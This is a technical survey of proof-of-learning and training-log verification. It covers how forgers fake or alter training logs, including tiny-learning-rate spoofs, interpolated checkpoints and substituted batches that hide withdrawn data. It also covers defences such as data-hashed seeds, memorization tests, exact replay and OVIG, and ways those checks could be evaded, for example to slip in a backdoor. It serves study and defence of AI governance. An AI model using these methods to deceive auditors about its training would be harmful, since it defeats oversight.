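False claims with early dates have worked against other methods of proving ownership. In many of these, an owner publishes a hash of some pictures with unusual labels and later accuses anyone whose model gives the same labels. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used pictures altered to mislead almost any model trained for the same task, which a false accuser can timestamp before the accused model exists. The claims succeeded against independently trained models,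 including the one behind Amazon's image recognition service. A training log is harder to prepare this way because it commits its author to exact weights, and two independent runs of ResNet-20 end with weights about 71 apart.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that the prover commit to the hyperparameters and training batches at the start of the run. A developer who wants to hide part of a run cannot prepare a false log at that point, because the final weights it must end at do not exist yet. Early commitment restricts a thief much less, because the thief already has the final weights. The thief can commit to random starting weights, arbitrary data and a tiny learning rate, wait as long as training would take, and then submit the forged log.

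### A seed computed from the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use a commitment to remove the choice of starting weights and batch order. They want to verify which data trained a model, for example when a regulator has banned some kinds of data. This is harder than proof-of-learning, because the check must withstand forgers who are willing to do more work than honest training takes. A protocol that withstood them would also serve as proof-of-learning. They present their own protocol as a set of heuristic tests and do not claim that it is provably secure.

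The prover hashes every example in the dataset, joins the hashes together, adds a number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here d_1 to d_a are the examples, H is the hash function and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The 32-bit number s_rand lets an honest prover run several experiments on the same data. The result, s, seeds two public random number generators, one for the starting weights and one for the order of the examples. The verifier can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone.

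The image attacks of Zhang and colleagues then become circular. To alter a picture so that it has a particular effect on training, the forger has to know the weights the network will have when it trains on that picture. But altering one pixel changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the pictures.

A forger can still try many seeds and keep the one that starts closest to the stolen weights, but this gains very little. If ResNet-20's starting weights are typically about 0.1 in size, the distance from a random start to the stolen weights varies by roughly 0.1 from one draw to the next. The best of all 4.3 billion values of s_rand would be only about 0.5 closer than the average. A fixed seed rules out Zhang's trick of assigning random values by rank, which reduced the distance from at least 55 to about 24.

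*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes a related method that includes the prover's identity in the seed. If a thief copies the owner's log and signs it with a different name, the starting weights in the log will be wrong for that name.

None of this stops the infinitesimal update attack, which works from any random start and with data in any order. The verifier also needs evidence that the checkpoints came from training on the listed data.

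### Testing for recently seen data

Choi and colleagues found such evidence in a temporary effect of training. Shortly after a language model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure this memorization as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on example d)

where both losses come from the model with weights W. The seed also determines which examples the prover must leave out of training, so the verifier has a supply of unseen ones.

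In an honest log, memorization of the examples listed between two checkpoints should jump at the second checkpoint. The verifier measures the jump for a sample of those examples and counts how many exceed the median jump for the whole training set. If the prover had trained on the data in some other order, about half would exceed it. With 100 examples, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, and the verifier can combine the evidence from many checkpoints.

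A second test estimates how much of the listed data the prover skipped. By definition, a tenth of unseen examples have jumps in the lowest tenth of the range for unseen data, ranked by size. Skipped examples are also unseen, so if the prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5 percent of the segment's examples should fall in that lowest tenth. If only 1 percent do, the prover can have skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

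These tests require only the loss, which takes about a third as much computation as a training step. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1 percent as many examples as the segment contains. The total is 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training. The verifier then re-runs any suspicious segments and a few random ones, which takes additional computation.

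For the re-runs, Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the average of the logged update's length and the verifier's update's length. The result is always between 0 and 2. A log made with tiny learning rates scores almost exactly 2, because the verifier's update is close to zero.

### Attacks on language models

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), just under one epoch, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated four kinds of false log:

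| Attack | What the prover did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joined two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Trained up to the fifth checkpoint, then placed the rest on a straight line to the final weights | No jump in memorization for the listed data |
| Data addition | Secretly added 50 percent more text, or 5 percent of program code, to one segment | An unusually large update, which then failed a re-run |
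| Data subtraction | Skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the listed data | Too many examples with small jumps in memorization |

The interpolation result matters most for PoL because Attack II and the infinitesimal update attack both place made-up checkpoints on a straight line. Choi and colleagues showed that a forger could space these points so that the loss on unseen data exactly followed the curve from honest training. Checking accuracy along the way would therefore have missed the forgery, but the memorization test exposed it with 1 percent of the data. They got the same result with a billion-weight model, the largest of their three Pythia models.

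A forger could respond by training each made-up checkpoint briefly on the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues note that this would move the weights an extra time, which might be visible. It would also take a lot of computation, because the verifier samples examples at random and the forger would have to train on nearly all of them. In a run of one epoch, that is about as much work as honest training, so the method might suit a developer who wants to hide some data but not a thief who wants to save effort.

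The protocol has several weaknesses, most of which Choi and colleagues list. It can miss small direct changes to the weights and small additions of data, including enough data to plant a backdoor. A prover might combine attacks, for instance by replacing some listed examples with secret ones so that the update has a normal size. A prover might also disguise a large change by training at a lower learning rate than the one recorded in the log. The seed requires the dataset to be complete before training starts, which excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it learns. The memorization effect was weaker late in training and in small models. For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, the test for skipped data did not give a useful limit even on accurate logs.

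Choi and colleagues tested only language models and warn that image models trained for many epochs may need different tests. The ResNets in the earlier forgeries were such models, so the claim that the protocol defeats those forgeries is based partly on argument rather than experiment. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the complete protocol.

### Real training steps by a cheaper route

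A stochastic spoof, in which every step is real, would pass any comparison between the log and a re-run. Fang and colleagues wrote down the assumption that a verifier makes when it dismisses this possibility:

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

F is any method that takes the dataset D and the stolen weights W_T and produces a valid log ending at those weights. P is the log of an honest run that ended there, and C measures the resources needed to produce a log. Fang and colleagues use the name "cheapness assumption" for the assumption that no valid log can be forged with few resources.

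A log is defined as valid if every step falls within the verifier's thresholds, so the infinitesimal update attack disproves the assumption when the threshold is fixed and loose. It is still unknown whether the assumption holds when the threshold is tight enough to admit only real training steps.

Fang and colleagues could prove only that logs produced with unusually little compute would be rare among honest ones. If the compute used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the average, at most 0.04 percent of them can use half the average or less. Someone repeating honest training would need at least 2,700 runs for a two-in-three chance of getting one such log. A verifier might therefore be able to detect a method that reliably produced these logs, but only if the low compute left a trace in the log, such as an unusually small number of steps. The result also places no limit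 on what a forger can do with the stolen weights.

The assumption certainly fails if the prover can choose any training rule. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forger who adds a term to the loss that measures the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones. If this term closes 1 percent of the remaining distance at each step, and the ordinary loss does not interfere, about 690 steps reduce the distance from 70 to 0.07. That is less than 1 percent of the steps in an honest run, and every step is reproducible.

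Jia and colleagues excluded this by requiring training algorithms from an accepted list. Chang and colleagues object that a prover may submit the training rule as a finished program, which a verifier cannot easily inspect. A verifier that relies on the low-compute assumption therefore has to run its own copy of an approved training program.

### Three attempts that failed

Fang's group had failed to build a stochastic spoof by reordering the data or creating new data. Altering the optimizer, which broke the scheme's rules, had also failed.

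In the reordering experiment, no single picture moved the weights closer to the target. This held for both ResNets and after different amounts of training, but it depends on the length of the steps. Suppose each step has length 1 and the stolen weights are 71 away. A step's sideways movement adds to the distance, so the step has to move the weights at least 0.007 in the right direction to bring them closer. In a batch of 128 pictures with unrelated sideways movements, most of that movement cancels, and an average of about 0.00006 in the right direction is enough. Single steps of this length therefore cannot show whether a picture leads away from the target or helps slightly. Repeating the experiment with a much lower learning rate would show this, because the sideways effect shrinks with the square of the step length.

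The attempt with new data failed because reducing the distance conflicted with ordinary training. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that a better way to balance the two might exist.

The altered optimizer, which combined recent updates, was still far from the stolen weights after 200 epochs, perhaps because it had too few directions to move in. A combination of updates can move the weights only in the directions of those updates, and an honest run has 78,000 updates for 270,000 weights. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, even the best combination of all 78,000 would leave about 84 percent of the original distance to the stolen weights.

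The history of PoL suggests that such failures are limited evidence of security. Zhang's Attack I, which tried to reach the stolen weights in one real step, also failed, but the same technique of adjusting pixels succeeded in Attack II, which aimed for steps that barely changed the weights. Somebody who had tried only Attack I might have concluded that altered images posed no threat. Fang's group made its three attempts on two image networks, and expected that progress in learning theory could produce better attacks.

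In later work, Chang and colleagues assume, without showing it, that finding data to produce a given update always takes more computation than the training step itself, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Even if this is true of every step, forging a whole log could still take less computation than honest training, because a forger may need far fewer steps. In Attack II on CIFAR-10, one forged step took as long as about 20 honest ones, but the forger needed only 1,000 steps instead of 78,000.

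*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed robust proof-of-learning as unsolved in 2024. By late 2026 nobody appears to have published either a stochastic spoof of a deep network or a proof that none exists. A successful spoof would also cast doubt on claims about training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two valid logs for the same model could list different examples. A forger can also try to create this contradiction by replacing the data in a genuine log.

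### How a seed makes the cheaper route harder

Choi and colleagues informally sketch an argument against stochastic spoofs that is better evidence than failed attempts to produce them. It applies if the starting weights depend on a hash of the data. The units within a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged. One of ResNet-20's wider layers has 64 units, which can be arranged in 64!, or about 10^89, ways. Ordinary training treats all the arrangements alike, so if a starting point leads to a certain model, the rearranged starting point leads to the same model with its units rearranged.

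A random start is equally likely to have any arrangement, and so is the model trained from it. If the arrangements of the stolen model are all far apart, at most about one start in 10^89 can lead close to the one the forger holds. This is true for any dataset, including one designed to pull the network towards the stolen weights. A forger could only change the data and compute the new seed, which would have the same tiny chance of working.

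The argument depends on different arrangements of a model's hidden units being far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove in general. For a particular stolen model, a verifier could estimate the distances by rearranging the units and measuring. The argument fails for linear models because they have no hidden units to rearrange, and a forger can move their weights to chosen values in one exact step.

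The defense also requires the forger to fix everything else before learning the seed. The formula for the seed includes the data but not the hyperparameters, so a forger could still adjust the learning rate at each step after seeing the starting weights. Hashing the hyperparameters together with the data would prevent this.

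## Rewriting which data a real training run used

The forgers described so far had stolen somebody else's model. A company that trained its own model may also want to falsify the log, to hide which data it used. Under the European Union's data protection law, people can withdraw personal data they let a company use. The company may then have to remove the data's effect from its models, which researchers call machine unlearning. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without the withdrawn records. This takes a lot of computation and can produce a noticeably different model. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) lists both among the incentives to cheat.

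Data forging avoids the retraining. The company keeps every checkpoint from the real run, but in the log it replaces each batch that contained a withdrawn record with a different batch that has nearly the same gradient. A verifier who repeats the step with the listed batch gets a result close to the next checkpoint and accepts it. The log then seems to show that the company never used the record.

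Thudi, Jia and colleagues introduced the method in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They concluded that a valid training log without the withdrawn records could not serve as a "proof of unlearning". The model's owner already has a log and needs to change only a few steps, whereas a thief has only the final weights and must invent a whole log. The researchers do not call this an attack on PoL itself, which is meant to expose stolen models.

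### Two batches with the same gradient

A linear model with two weights shows how a substitution can work. Each picture has two pixels, and the model predicts a number by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label, so the gradient for one picture is that difference times the pixel values. Suppose both weights are currently 1:

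| Batch | Pixels | Prediction | Label | Difference | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | (4, 2) |
| True | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Forged | (3, 2) | 5 | 4 | 1 | (3, 2) |
| Forged | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The batches have no picture in common, but both have a mean gradient of (2.5, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.8). A verifier would accept the forged batch even with exact arithmetic and a threshold of zero.

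The forged batch matches the true one only at the original weights. At (0.75, 0.8), the true batch has a mean gradient of (1.475, 1) and the forged batch has one of (0.55, 0.625), so the next steps would end about 0.1 apart. If the true batch were used again at those weights, the company would need a new substitute or a verifier with δ above 0.1. Since training normally uses each record once per epoch, hiding one record in a 200-epoch log takes 200 substitutions.

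### Searching for a substitute

Thudi and colleagues found substitutes by random search rather than by solving equations. Their program excludes the withdrawn record, draws a sample of the other records, and forms M random batches from it. It then runs one training step from the logged checkpoint with each batch and lists the batch whose result is closest to the next logged checkpoint.

Each substitution takes M gradient computations, so hiding a record does not always take less computation than retraining. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 1,000 has 60 steps. Hiding one record then saves computation only if M is below 60. For larger M, the company mainly benefits by keeping its model.

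The search works because averaging makes large batches resemble each other. Let σ be the typical distance between the update from a single record and the average update over all records. For a random batch of b records, the chance that its update lies more than ε from that average is at most

σ²/(bε²)

Two batches that both lie within ε of the average are at most 2ε apart, so either can replace the other if δ is at least 2ε. If σ is 0.01 and δ is 0.002, the formula gives a nontrivial guarantee once b exceeds 100. If δ is instead 2 × 10^-8, b has to exceed a trillion.

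Thudi and colleagues used this bound to prove that, for every δ above zero, almost any dataset belongs to a larger one that a completely different dataset can replace. The result assumes that the owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited further data. The proof requires the owner to choose the batch size after learning δ, so it does not cover a verifier who sets δ after seeing a log with a given batch size.

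In tests on LeNet-5 and MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, training on substitute batches of 1,000 images ended about 10^-6 from the logged checkpoint in all 100 trials. When the search could draw on only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10^-4. Smaller batches gave much larger errors, as the formula predicts.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that a company cannot use a model's weights or training log to prove that a record was not used in training. At most, the company can show that it followed an unlearning procedure that outsiders can audit. A cryptographic proof that each training step took place would not be enough, because the company could rerun the steps with forged batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for such proofs, therefore adds separate defences against two published methods of choosing those batches. Choi and colleagues' seed would also obstruct the forgery, because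 removing a record would change the starting weights, which the forger needs to keep.

### Comparing forged errors with honest noise

Thudi and colleagues did not compare their error of 10^-6 with the error of an honest re-run. Suliman and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They argue that an informed verifier would set δ no higher than the error of an honest re-run, so a forgery succeeds only if its errors are about as small.

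To measure the noise, they trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights: a small fully connected network on census records, LeNet on MNIST, a transformer on film reviews, and the convolutional network VGGmini on CIFAR-10. They saved a checkpoint after every step, re-ran each step ten times, and recorded the largest distance. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the noise was about 10^-8 for LeNet and at most 10^-6 for the transformer, the noisiest of the four. Varying the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the noise by at most a factor of ten, and larger networks were not consistently noisier.

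The hardware and the number format affected the noise more. Most of the noise comes from auto-tuning, in which the software times several routines for the same calculation and picks the fastest, so the order of addition can vary. Turning auto-tuning off removed the noise on the same type of graphics processor, but increased the error between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. Doing some of the calculations in a 16-bit format, either float16 or bfloat16, also increased the noise.

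| One training step of LeNet on MNIST | Distance from the logged checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Honest, same processor type, auto-tuning off | 0 |
| Honest, same processor type | 10^-8 |
| Honest, different processor type | 10^-7 |
| Honest, different processor type, auto-tuning off | 10^-6 |
| Honest, float16 | 9 × 10^-6 |
| Honest, bfloat16 | 7 × 10^-5 |
| Forged batch of 1,000, reported by Thudi and colleagues | 10^-6 |
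| Forged batch with every picture replaced, 32-bit, from Suliman and colleagues | 10^-4 or more |

Suliman and colleagues then used Thudi's search to forge batches in these logs. When they replaced every record in a batch, the errors for all four networks were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, both at 32-bit precision and with float16. With bfloat16, the errors were about 100 times the largest honest error. A variant that swaps each record for its nearest neighbour of the same class performed similarly.

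Their errors for LeNet are at least a hundred times those Thudi's group reported for the same network and dataset, and neither paper explains the difference. But even Thudi's figure is a hundred times the noise on a single type of processor.

Replacing a single record is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. The errors then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest noise, depending on the network's loss on the withdrawn record at that point in training. A record that the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so another such record can take its place. Early in training, most records still have large gradients, so good substitutes are hard to find. A company would have to replace the record's early appearances too, and a verifier who checked one of them could expose the forgery.

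The forged errors were closest in size to the noise with bfloat16 and one record replaced in a batch of 100. They were about as large as the noise or ten times as large, though again not consistently throughout training.

### Whether a batch is forgeable depends on the threshold

Whether a forged batch passes depends on the verifier's choice of δ. At δ = 10^-8, a verifier would reject all the forged LeNet batches in the table. But Suliman and colleagues point out that a verifier who measured the noise only on its own RTX 4090 and chose this δ would also reject an honest company that trained on a V100, where the error can reach 10^-6. Raising δ to 10^-6 would let that company pass, but would make Thudi's reported forgeries borderline.

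With the thresholds suggested for PoL in 2021, the company would hardly need to search. In the earlier ResNet-20 example, ordinary batches had gradients of length about 8. If two such batches are each used for one step of plain gradient descent from the same checkpoint, with a learning rate of 0.01, the results are at most about 0.16 apart. A verifier who checked single steps with the blog post's threshold of about 0.7 would therefore accept almost any ordinary batch in place of any other.

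Suliman's four networks did not include ResNet-20, so the measurements do not establish how far δ could be lowered for it. Jia and colleagues had measured single-step errors of up to 0.07 for ResNet-20, far above any in Suliman's results. Making the threshold proportional to the update stops forgeries that use tiny learning rates, but it would help less here because a good substitute batch produces nearly the same update as the true one.

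Dixit and colleagues calculated how quickly substitute records become rarer as the tolerance, ε, falls. In linear regression, the volume of possible records whose gradient is within ε of a given record's is roughly proportional to ε, and for very small ε it is proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of input values. They proved similar bounds for more complex models. A random record is therefore very unlikely to be a good substitute, and they argue that a forger would have to use unusual data, which a statistical test could detect.

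That does not follow for every forgery, because a slightly altered copy of the withdrawn record is also a substitute and looks as ordinary as the original. Suppose the company changes one pixel of one picture in a batch of 1,000 by one brightness level, or 1/255 of the full range. If the picture's gradient changes by as much as the pixel does, a learning rate of 0.01 gives an error of 0.01 × (1/255)/1,000, or about 4 × 10^-8. This error falls between the honest noise on one type of processor and the noise between two types. Such a batch could also win under Suliman's rules, which require only that one record differ from the original. An auditor who wants to know whether a company used somebody's picture must therefore also look for near-copies.

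### If the verifier tolerates no error

A verifier could avoid choosing a tolerance by setting δ to zero, as Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) advocate in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They argue that somebody with the original seeds, software and hardware can repeat training exactly, so any error is a sign of cheating. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. The method for exact replication in *Optimistic Verifiable Training* weakens that objection, but the company has to use it from the start.

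Baluta and colleagues found conditions that guarantee no other batch gives exactly the same update at a given checkpoint, and a verifier can check them efficiently. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that Thudi's method had classed as forgeable. The results are compatible because Thudi's group allowed a small error and Baluta's did not.

Checking that the gradients of all records in a dataset are linearly independent can rule out every substitute batch of the same size. Independence means that no record's gradient is a weighted sum of the others. If two different batches of the same size had the same mean gradient, setting the two means equal would make one record's gradient a weighted sum of others, which independence rules out. LeNet has 61,706 weights and MNIST has 60,000 images, so there are enough dimensions for all the gradients to be independent.

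Baluta's group also showed that small errors in the forged steps grow during training and produce a clearly different final model. A PoL verifier misses this growth because it starts each check from a logged checkpoint. A verifier who could repeat training exactly could instead run the listed batches from the beginning and compare only the final weights.

Suliman and colleagues asked whether a forger who can invent pictures, rather than only reuse those in the original dataset, can find exact substitutes. For a batch of one, they proved that a fully connected network's gradient determines the picture and its label. Each unit in the first layer has a bias, a weight that is not multiplied by an input. If the gradient for a unit's bias is e, the gradient for its connection to a pixel with value x is ex, so dividing the second by the first gives x. The proof overlooks pictures for which e is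 zero in every first-layer unit. This can happen in networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Two different pictures with the same label give the same gradient if both make the input to every first-layer unit negative.

With larger batches, the pictures can change in ways that cancel out. The changes must leave the input to every first-layer unit as it was and add nothing to the batch's gradient. For pictures with d pixels and a first layer of h units, this gives h(d + b) equations for db pixel changes. There are infinitely many solutions if

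db > h(d + b)

For MNIST, with d = 784, this requires at least 9 images per batch if the layer has 8 units, and at least 115 if it has 100. The inequality never holds with 784 units or more. Suliman and colleagues used the method to alter 32 digit images for a network with 8 hidden units and got an error of about 10^-7. For single-layer networks, they could also make batches with entirely different images and labels.

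But the solutions to these equations are usually not valid data. They can be any real numbers, whereas pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each label must name exactly one class. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid solution, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. The two-pixel example does not contradict this, because its labels could be any number.

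They also searched by brute force, using four-pixel pictures in three classes, with two to six brightness levels. They found no exact substitute in any of the 14 settings they could search completely, the largest of which had about 7.6 million possible batches. This is weak evidence about realistic sizes. Even a linear classifier for these pictures has 12 weights, so its gradient takes 384 bits at 32-bit precision. With so few batches and so many possible gradients, a chance match would be extremely unlikely.

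For large batches of larger pictures, there are far more valid batches than possible gradients. A thousand MNIST pictures contain about 6.3 million bits, while a gradient for LeNet has only about 2 million. Nearly every batch must therefore share its computed gradient with others. Most of these batches would look like random noise, and counting them doesn't provide a way to find one, let alone one made up of plausible digits.

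In a talk about the 2023 paper, Baluta called an unforgeable training step "collision-resistant", a term for hash functions whose collisions exist but nobody knows how to find. Baluta's group checks conditions that prove a particular step is unforgeable, but Suliman and colleagues note that the analysis covers only the existing attacks, which take their substitutes from the original dataset. That a step also resists forgery with invented pictures is only a conjecture. *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, Suliman's 2026 doctoral thesis, which includes the forging paper, concludes that informed verifiers can detect data forging and supports the use of training logs as evidence of which data a model learned from. The measurements justify this conclusion for the search attacks tested on four small networks, provided the verifier knows how much noise honest training produces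 on the hardware the company used.

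## Later replay checks and the attackers they were tested against

The forgeries of 2021 and 2022 worked because the verifier tolerated small differences and the forger wrote almost everything else in the log. Four designs published between 2024 and 2026 still have someone re-run parts of the training, but each changes at least one of these two conditions. Two are for outsourced training, where the client and the trainer agree on the data and on settings such as the learning rate before work begins. The trainer can then no longer log a tiny learning rate without contradicting the agreement.

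### Making two machines agree exactly

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh eliminated the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer and an auditor compute in 64-bit precision and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes nearly all the differences between results from different types of graphics processor. Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of the midpoint between adjacent 32-bit values, because one party rounds up and the other rounds down.

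To prevent this, the trainer records which way it rounded. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place:

| Trainer's result | Auditor's result | Entry in the log | Value both parties use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2501, rounds up to 0.3 | 0.2499, would round down to 0.2 | "Up" | 0.3 |
| 0.3001, rounds down to 0.3 | 0.2999, rounds up to 0.3 | "Ignore" | 0.3 |

In the first case, the auditor follows the log and rounds up. In the second, following the log would be a mistake because it would round 0.2999 down to 0.2. The trainer therefore records a rounding direction only if its result is far enough from the rounded value, for example more than a quarter of the rounding step away.

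Disputes then work as follows:

1. During training, the trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
2. If the client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the whole training with the trainer's seeds and rounding log, and builds a second tree.
3. If the roots match, the trainer passes. Otherwise the two parties follow the differing branches down to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.
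4. A judge has to re-run only the steps just before that checkpoint, and can penalize whichever party was wrong.

The exact matches for ResNet-50 and GPT-2 depended on the rounding log, because runs on different processors diverged when rounded to 32 bits without it. Srivastava and colleagues also had to replace a random number generator that produced different numbers on different processors from the same seed when a program requested more than 40,960 at a time.

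Compared with training without rounding and logging, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. An audit so takes more computation than the training itself, which violates the first of proof-of-learning's two computation requirements. However, a client needs an audit only when it suspects something.

The rounding log also takes a lot of storage. For ResNet-50, the compressed log took 91 to 96 megabytes per step, about as much as saving all 23 million weights each time. That is more than 7 terabytes for the full run of about 78,000 steps. GPT-2's log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with about 470 for a 32-bit copy of its weights. Most of the log was unnecessary, since the auditor made only 20 to 25 corrections per step out of tens or hundreds of millions of logged values, and needed none when both parties rounded to 27 bits.

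The auditor re-runs everything with no tolerance for differences, so neither decoys nor interpolated checkpoints can pass. This conclusion rests on the design alone, because the group simulated no dishonest trainers. It also requires the client to consult at least one honest auditor.

But a dishonest trainer can forge the rounding log too. Srivastava and colleagues considered a trainer who knows the auditor's processor and picks the rounding direction wherever the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a midpoint. With n such cases, the trainer can choose among 2^n models. At 25 cases per step over 78,000 steps, n is about two million, though the group called it small. Their measurements are better evidence that the trainer has little room to change the model. Models trained on different processors ended only 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in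 a different order. However, the differences between processors arose by accident, and a trainer who chose every rounding direction might move the model further.

The published correction rule gives the trainer even more freedom. The auditor follows the logged direction whenever its own rounding went the other way, without checking that its result was near a midpoint. A trainer who logged false directions could shift any logged value by up to one rounding step, which is about one part in ten million at 32 bits. The auditor could prevent this by ignoring directions that are implausible given its own result. The group left it to future work to determine what a trainer could achieve by manipulating the log.

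### Measuring how much honest runs differ

Su and colleagues kept a tolerance but based it on measurements. Their system, OVIG, is for outsourced fine-tuning:

1. The client publishes the starting model, the data and the complete training recipe. The client, or somebody it appoints, runs a short stretch of honest training on different processors and measures how much the gradients differ.
2. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint every s steps, and publishes a commitment to all the checkpoints.
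3. Random numbers that did not exist before the commitment select some of the intervals between checkpoints.
4. Each member of a committee re-runs the selected intervals. For each one, the member computes the gradient on a fixed batch at its own endpoint and at the provider's endpoint, then compares the two gradients entry by entry.

The tolerance sets a separate limit on the difference at each of 23 percentiles, including the median and the 90th. A second set of limits applies to relative differences. The deployed limits are three times the values from honest runs. An interval fails if it exceeds any of them.

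The group calibrated the limits on ten processors, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Without the factor of three, at most 0.43 percent of honest steps failed. With it, the highest failure rate was 1.1 percent, when the group calibrated on one dataset and trained on another. The same limits produced no rejections on the dataset used for calibration. Because a provider has to pass every selected interval, an honest one facing 25 checks at the 1.1 percent rate would fail about 24 percent of the time (1 − 0.989^25).

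The main test of OVIG covered four shortcuts a dishonest provider could take: leaving out one tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, secretly calculating at 16-bit precision, or altering part of the input data. The tests used the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT, the image classifier ResNet-152, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each test included 200 altered intervals among 1,000, and OVIG checked them all. It rejected every altered interval and no honest ones, for an attack success rate of 0 percent.

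These providers did not try to stay within the limits. With one-step intervals, their gradient differences averaged between about 700 and 2.4 million times the limit. The tests also did not include tiny learning rates, which OVIG's fixed recipe rules out, or decoys, which fail because the intervals are chosen after the commitment. Tiny learning rates would become a threat again in an ownership dispute, where the prover chooses the recipe. Neighbouring checkpoints in a log made with a tiny learning rate have similar gradients, so the log could pass if the limits came from ordinary training. Limits calibrated at the declared learning rate should be much lower, as a relative threshold would be.

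Su and colleagues also designed an attack against their own check, OVIG. At each step, the provider adds a small multiple of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, using the largest multiple it can find that still passes the check. For each model, they tested the attack on 100 examples chosen because the correct answer narrowly beat the runner-up. Without a check, the attack changed 86 percent of the answers for Qwen3-4B and all of them for BERT and ResNet-152, but with OVIG it changed none.

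The group ran the same attack against a check on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, with a threshold calibrated on honest runs:

| Steps per interval | BERT, weight distance | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | ResNet-152, weight distance | All three, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Careful calibration was therefore not enough to make a single distance threshold safe, but comparing gradients also has a weakness. If the provider changes the weights by a small amount v, the gradient on the committee's batch changes by approximately Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that batch. The check cannot detect a change for which Hv is close to zero. The provider knows in advance which batch the committee will use, so it could look for changes that hardly affect the gradient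 on that batch but do affect the model's outputs on other inputs, such as those containing a backdoor trigger. The group's attack did not search for such changes and adjusted only the size of a change whose direction was already fixed.

The 0 percent success rate also applies only to intervals the committee checks. In the group's example, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and the committee checks 25 of them. Checking them adds 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting calibration. A provider who alters a fifth of the intervals has a 0.8^25, or 0.4 percent, chance of escaping detection, but one who alters a single interval escapes 95 percent of the time.

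OVIG relies on a deposit to deter the second kind of provider. Cheating does not pay if the deposit is greater than

[S + (1 − p)V]/(p − η) − R

where S is the cost the provider saves by cheating, V is any private benefit from a successful cheat, p is the chance of detection, η is the chance of rejecting honest work, and R is the payment for the job. The example requires a deposit of about $493. With p at 5 percent and η at 0.5 percent, each extra dollar of private benefit adds about $21, so a backdoor worth $100,000 to the provider would require more than $2 million.

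The client also has to trust that most committee members are honest and that the calibration was done honestly. The design does not address attacks on the optimizer's saved state, such as its momentum. But OVIG requires much less storage and computation than exact replay when only a small part of a model changes. In the group's comparison, the rounding log still had to cover the whole model, took about 1,150 times as much storage as OVIG, and added 4.75 times as much computation.

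### Recovering the data from the checkpoints

Chang and colleagues returned to disputes over stolen models and tried to derive a test from a general description of the forger. They classified forgeries by whether the forger gets the checkpoints by running the submitted training program or invents them first, and by whether the forger manipulates the program or the data.

Chang's group itself broke one earlier scheme, a 2023 method that examines six statistics of the checkpoints without using the training data. When the log had a checkpoint only every five epochs, five of the statistics were the same for an honest log and a forged one. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in the honest log, but it was 0.021 there and 0.019 in the forged one. The group's forger had all the training data and knew the owner's starting weights, which the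 scheme's designers had not allowed. For schemes based on re-running training, the group relied on the attacks by Zhang's and Fang's groups.

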